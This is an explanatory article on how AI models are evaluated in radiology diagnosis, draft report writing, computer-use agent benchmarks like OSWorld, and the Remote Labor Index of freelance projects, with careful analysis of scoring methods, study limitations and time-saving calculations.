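### Diagnosing hard cases from one image

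*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five general models on 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Two radiologists chose difficult cases with a single diagnosis that an expert could make from the image alone. The models received no patient history and had to name one diagnosis without expressing any doubt. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

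In November 2025 the same group repeated the test with a newer model, as they describe in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The table combines both sets of results:

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Four qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, average of three runs through the API | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, one run in the web interface | 51% |
| Four trainees | 45% |
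| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The rise from 29% to 57% between two versions of Gemini is large. The claim that Gemini overtook trainees is shakier. The original paper also reports the trainees' scores by type of scan: 57% on the 24 CT scans, 58% on the 13 MRI scans and 53% on the 13 X-rays. Their overall average should then be

$$\frac{24 \times 57 + 13 \times 58 + 13 \times 53}{50} \approx 56\%$$

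and not 45%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives the published 30%. If 56% is right, Gemini was about level with the trainees.

The lab released a second version, RadLE 2.0, in July 2026 with 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. Models rate their own confidence, and they gain 10 points for a confident right answer and lose 10 for a confident wrong one. They may also answer "I don't know", which scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000.

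A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 60% right would gain 1,200 points and lose 800, for a total of 400. If it instead answered "I don't know" in three-quarters of the cases it got wrong, it would lose only 200 points, for a total of 1,000.

The radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists. Much of the gap in scores therefore came from deciding when to abstain, which was also a weakness of VisionPal. Several models trained specifically for medicine answered almost every case and were often confidently wrong.

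### Draft reports at Northwestern Medicine

Most of a radiologist's cases are much easier than these, but writing them up takes time. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a model that drafts a report within seconds of an X-ray at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system. A radiologist looks at the images, edits the draft and signs the report, much as they would with a trainee's.

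The researchers built the model for this job and trained it on the health system's own data. It has about 211 million parameters, less than a seventh as many as Kosmos-1. But it receives more information than the models in RadLE did, including the reason for the examination and an earlier X-ray for comparison.

Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 reports. The researchers compared these with the same number of earlier reports by the same people:

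| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per report | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds |
| Reports with a later addendum | 16 | 17 |

The drafts saved radiologists 29.4 seconds per report, or 15.5%, with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. At that rate, work that used to take 79 shifts would take about 67. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts did not speed up similarly over the same period.

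Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy or writing quality. A sample of that size is good evidence against a large drop in quality, but it could easily miss a small increase in rare, serious mistakes.

The study wasn't randomised. Radiologists had to select the draft in their reporting software, and they may have done so more often for simple cases. The two groups of reports covered similar parts of the body, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

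Radiologists also changed a lot of the text. The researchers measured the changes with the word error rate, which is like OmniDocBench's edit distance but counts words instead of characters and divides by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for all others, yet the researchers found no evidence that drafts for the others saved less time. A metric based on shared wording, such as CIDEr, would probably have given these drafts much lower scores and so been a poor guide to their usefulness. However, the study included only 2,189 of these drafts, so it could have missed a moderate difference in time saved.

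The researchers also used the drafts to look for urgent cases of pneumothorax, in which air around a lung can make it collapse. They ran this system on 97,651 X-rays without sending doctors any alerts. It flagged 24 of the 33 unexpected cases that needed urgent attention, typically within 24 seconds, while radiologists typically took 24.5 minutes to notify the clinical team. It flagged about one X-ray a day, and 72% of those showed a pneumothorax.

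A first reader missed a large pneumothorax in one patient, who went home from the emergency department and had to be called back six hours later. An alert might have prevented that, but a silent trial can't show how doctors would have responded to one.

### Later trials and the radiologist's part

Northwestern later extended the approach to CT. Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes a study, presented in December 2025, of 52,230 CT scans in which reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter.

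A randomised trial suggests that drafts can also improve quality. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* tested Janus-Pro-CXR, a general DeepSeek model adapted to chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without its drafts. For each patient, one radiologist from each group wrote a report. Reports written with drafts had an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those written without. Scores for reports written with drafts also varied less, which suggests that the drafts helped most with the weakest reports. A senior radiologist corrected every report before doctors used it.

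In a large study of chest X-rays, reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports without editing, close to the 73.3% they accepted from radiologists, according to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review from September 2026. But models differ greatly in how often they invent findings. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on emergency patients and found hallucination rates from 0.3% to 17.4%. At the highest rate, about one report in six contains invented findings, and a radiologist who has to look for them gains much less from a draft.

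### Is it the model or the workflow?

A draft report can save time even when no model has processed the image. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited either a standard template or a simulated AI draft written by GPT-4. The researchers deliberately put one to three errors into half of the drafts. Average reporting time still fell 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft, and the final reports had no significant increase in clinically important errors. With three readers, the study is weak evidence about safety, but it shows that much of the time saved can come from having text to edit.

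A 2026 study of bedside chest X-rays more directly separated the effect of structured forms from the effect of AI. According to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting*, radiologists were more efficient with a structured form than with free text, partly because the form kept their eyes on the image. Having AI fill in the form beforehand improved their accuracy. A hospital that introduced both at once could easily credit the AI with time saved by the form.

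The effect of AI also depends on the kind of case. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review from November 2026, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from X-rays that the AI classified as normal. Reading time for the others stayed at about 18.5 seconds.

Detection tools can also slow radiologists down because someone has to decide which detections are real, according to Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging (Imaging Technology News, 2026). However, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting was substantially faster when AI both sorted the queue and drafted the reports.

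The first RadLE results would not have predicted these successes. Northwestern's trial used a far smaller model than GPT-5 and ended more than a year before GPT-5 scored 30% on RadLE. RadLE tests whether a model can make a final diagnosis of a hard case from one image, while a draft only has to be a useful start on an ordinary case. RadLE is more relevant to patients who upload a scan to a chatbot and have no radiologist to correct the answer. Northwestern's results are likewise weak evidence of how well a general chatbot reads scans.

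### Operating a computer from screenshots

An agent that operates a computer receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a keystroke, and then receives a new screenshot. It repeats this until it marks the task as done. The best-known test of these agents is OSWorld, which XLANG Lab released in April 2024. It has 369 tasks on a virtual computer with ordinary software.

Each OSWorld task has one script that sets up the computer and another that checks the result. If the task is to add a chart to a spreadsheet, for example, the second script can open the saved file and check that the right chart is there. The agent can complete the task in any way, but it gets no credit if it finds the correct menu and then doesn't save the file. This makes OSWorld much closer to real work than tests of pointing such as ScreenSpot-Pro.

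A table in R&D World (2026) shows five models from Anthropic and OpenAI scoring between 78.7% and 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 version of OSWorld. But the original OSWorld tasks take a person only about two minutes on average.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim back expenses. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to an email that arrives during the task, and ask a simulated user about an inconsistency.

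The scripts check an average of 27 points per task. The strict score counts only tasks in which every point is right, while the partial score gives credit for each one. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of the new tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. On the tasks it didn't complete, it therefore earned an average of

$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 43\%$$

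of the available credit.

Agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived during the task and guessed when they should have asked. They rarely failed because they clicked in the wrong place. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. A test of screen reading would have missed most of these problems, as the original OSWorld did.

The tasks are realistic, but about 90% came from a small team of annotators who had learned the software from tutorials and documentation. Only a few came from interviews with people who do such work for a living.

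Scores have risen quickly since June. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Its table labels these results "partial", which apparently means they include credit for unfinished tasks. An agent that got 89% of the points on every task would not have finished any of them. A tracker run by the company Steel lists a best strict score of 32.0% on OSWorld 2.0, although partial scores there exceed 75%. Fable 5.2 may well complete more than 32% of tasks, but we can't tell how many from its partial score.

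Better tools can raise these scores without improving the model's vision. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets an agent type commands as well as click, whereas the agents in the main official results mostly rely on the screen. An agent that can type commands can read a file directly instead of scrolling through it on screen. This helps users, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the model understands what is on the screen.

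### When delegating a computer task saves time

There is little public evidence on how well agents perform in deployment. *OSWorld 2.0* acknowledges that it remains unclear how much real work they can complete. Their speed in deployment is also unknown. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that agents often took inefficient routes that caused long delays, even when they succeeded.

A simple calculation shows why the success rate alone isn't enough. Suppose that a task takes a person *T* minutes, that instructing the agent and checking its work takes *r* minutes, and that the agent succeeds with probability *p*. If the person notices every failure and has to start again, the average time with the agent is

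$$r + (1 - p)\,T$$

Using the model saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less time than the task's length multiplied by the model's success rate. For a two-minute task with an 83.5% success rate, the limit is 1.7 minutes. For a 1.6-hour task with a 20.6% success rate, it is about 20 minutes. Opus 4.8 could therefore save more time per task on the benchmark where it scored much lower.

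Whether it would is uncertain. Checking an expenses claim against receipts, emails and bank records could easily take 20 minutes, and a person who checks less carefully may submit the wrong amount. But a half-finished task is often worth keeping, and the calculation leaves out its value.

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of which they had bought from freelancers. Agents got the original brief and files and had to produce the finished work. The projects included architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

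Three trained evaluators compare the result with what the freelancer delivered. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the result and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded in six of 240 projects (2.5%). These six were cheaper than average and accounted for 1.2% of the total value. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The margin of error is about ±6 points, far too small to explain the increase.

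The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in the original study, but that is less impressive than it sounds. When almost everything fails, agreement is easy. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about

$$1 - 2 \times 0.03 \times 0.97 \approx 94\%$$

of the time. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They re-examined every project that evaluators had passed, and two of them rechecked 50 randomly chosen comparisons without finding any good work that had been wrongly rejected. With scores near 40%, many more decisions will be close, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

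### How much of the freelance work depends on seeing

Much of the work is visual, and so were some of the early failures. Agents produced floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, and a house that looked different between 3D views. Mazeika and colleagues link many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web design, where checking means looking at the result.

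Other failures had little to do with vision. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, for example an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Some successes, such as sound editing and report writing, did not need vision either. Agents also had separate tools for generating images, and making a good logo takes different skills from noticing flaws in one.

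GPT-5 scored slightly higher using a command line (1.7%) than operating a screen (0.8%), but that is only four projects against two. The overall score can't show how much of the later progress came from better vision.

Anthropic's table allows a rough check of whether other benchmarks would have forecast it:

| Model | Chartography | OSWorld 2.1 (partial) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.4% | 89.3% | 41.3% |
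| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.4% | 87.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 79.5% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.8% | 83.5% | 17.9% |

Fable 5.2 scores highest on chart reading, computer tasks and freelance projects, so either of the first two tests would have identified the best model for freelance work, but not the size of its lead. GPT-6 Astra reads charts almost as well and Opus 5.5 is close behind on computer tasks, yet each completed only about half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 was far worse than Astra at reading charts but completed only seven fewer projects. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results give no sign that chart reading is what limits agents.

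### What a client would change

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark, since no client commissioned the agents' work. The researchers excluded projects that needed contact with the client or a team, and told the agents not to ask questions. They also left out content writing, because models could already do much of it. The index may therefore understate how much freelance writing agents can do and overstate how much they can do in jobs that depend on conversation.

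A client who could reply might turn some failures into successes with one short message saying that a file won't open or that a video is too short. Another attempt is cheap, since the average attempt in the original study cost $2.34.

The client's time is the larger expense. Evaluators needed an average of 11.4 minutes per project, even with a professional's finished version for comparison. A real client has no such version and may not know enough about, for example, structural drawings to notice a mistake. An experienced architect could use an agent that fails most of the time, because the failures would be obvious to them. Someone who hires a freelancer because they lack the skill is in much the same position as VisionPal's users, who often had to take the answer on trust.
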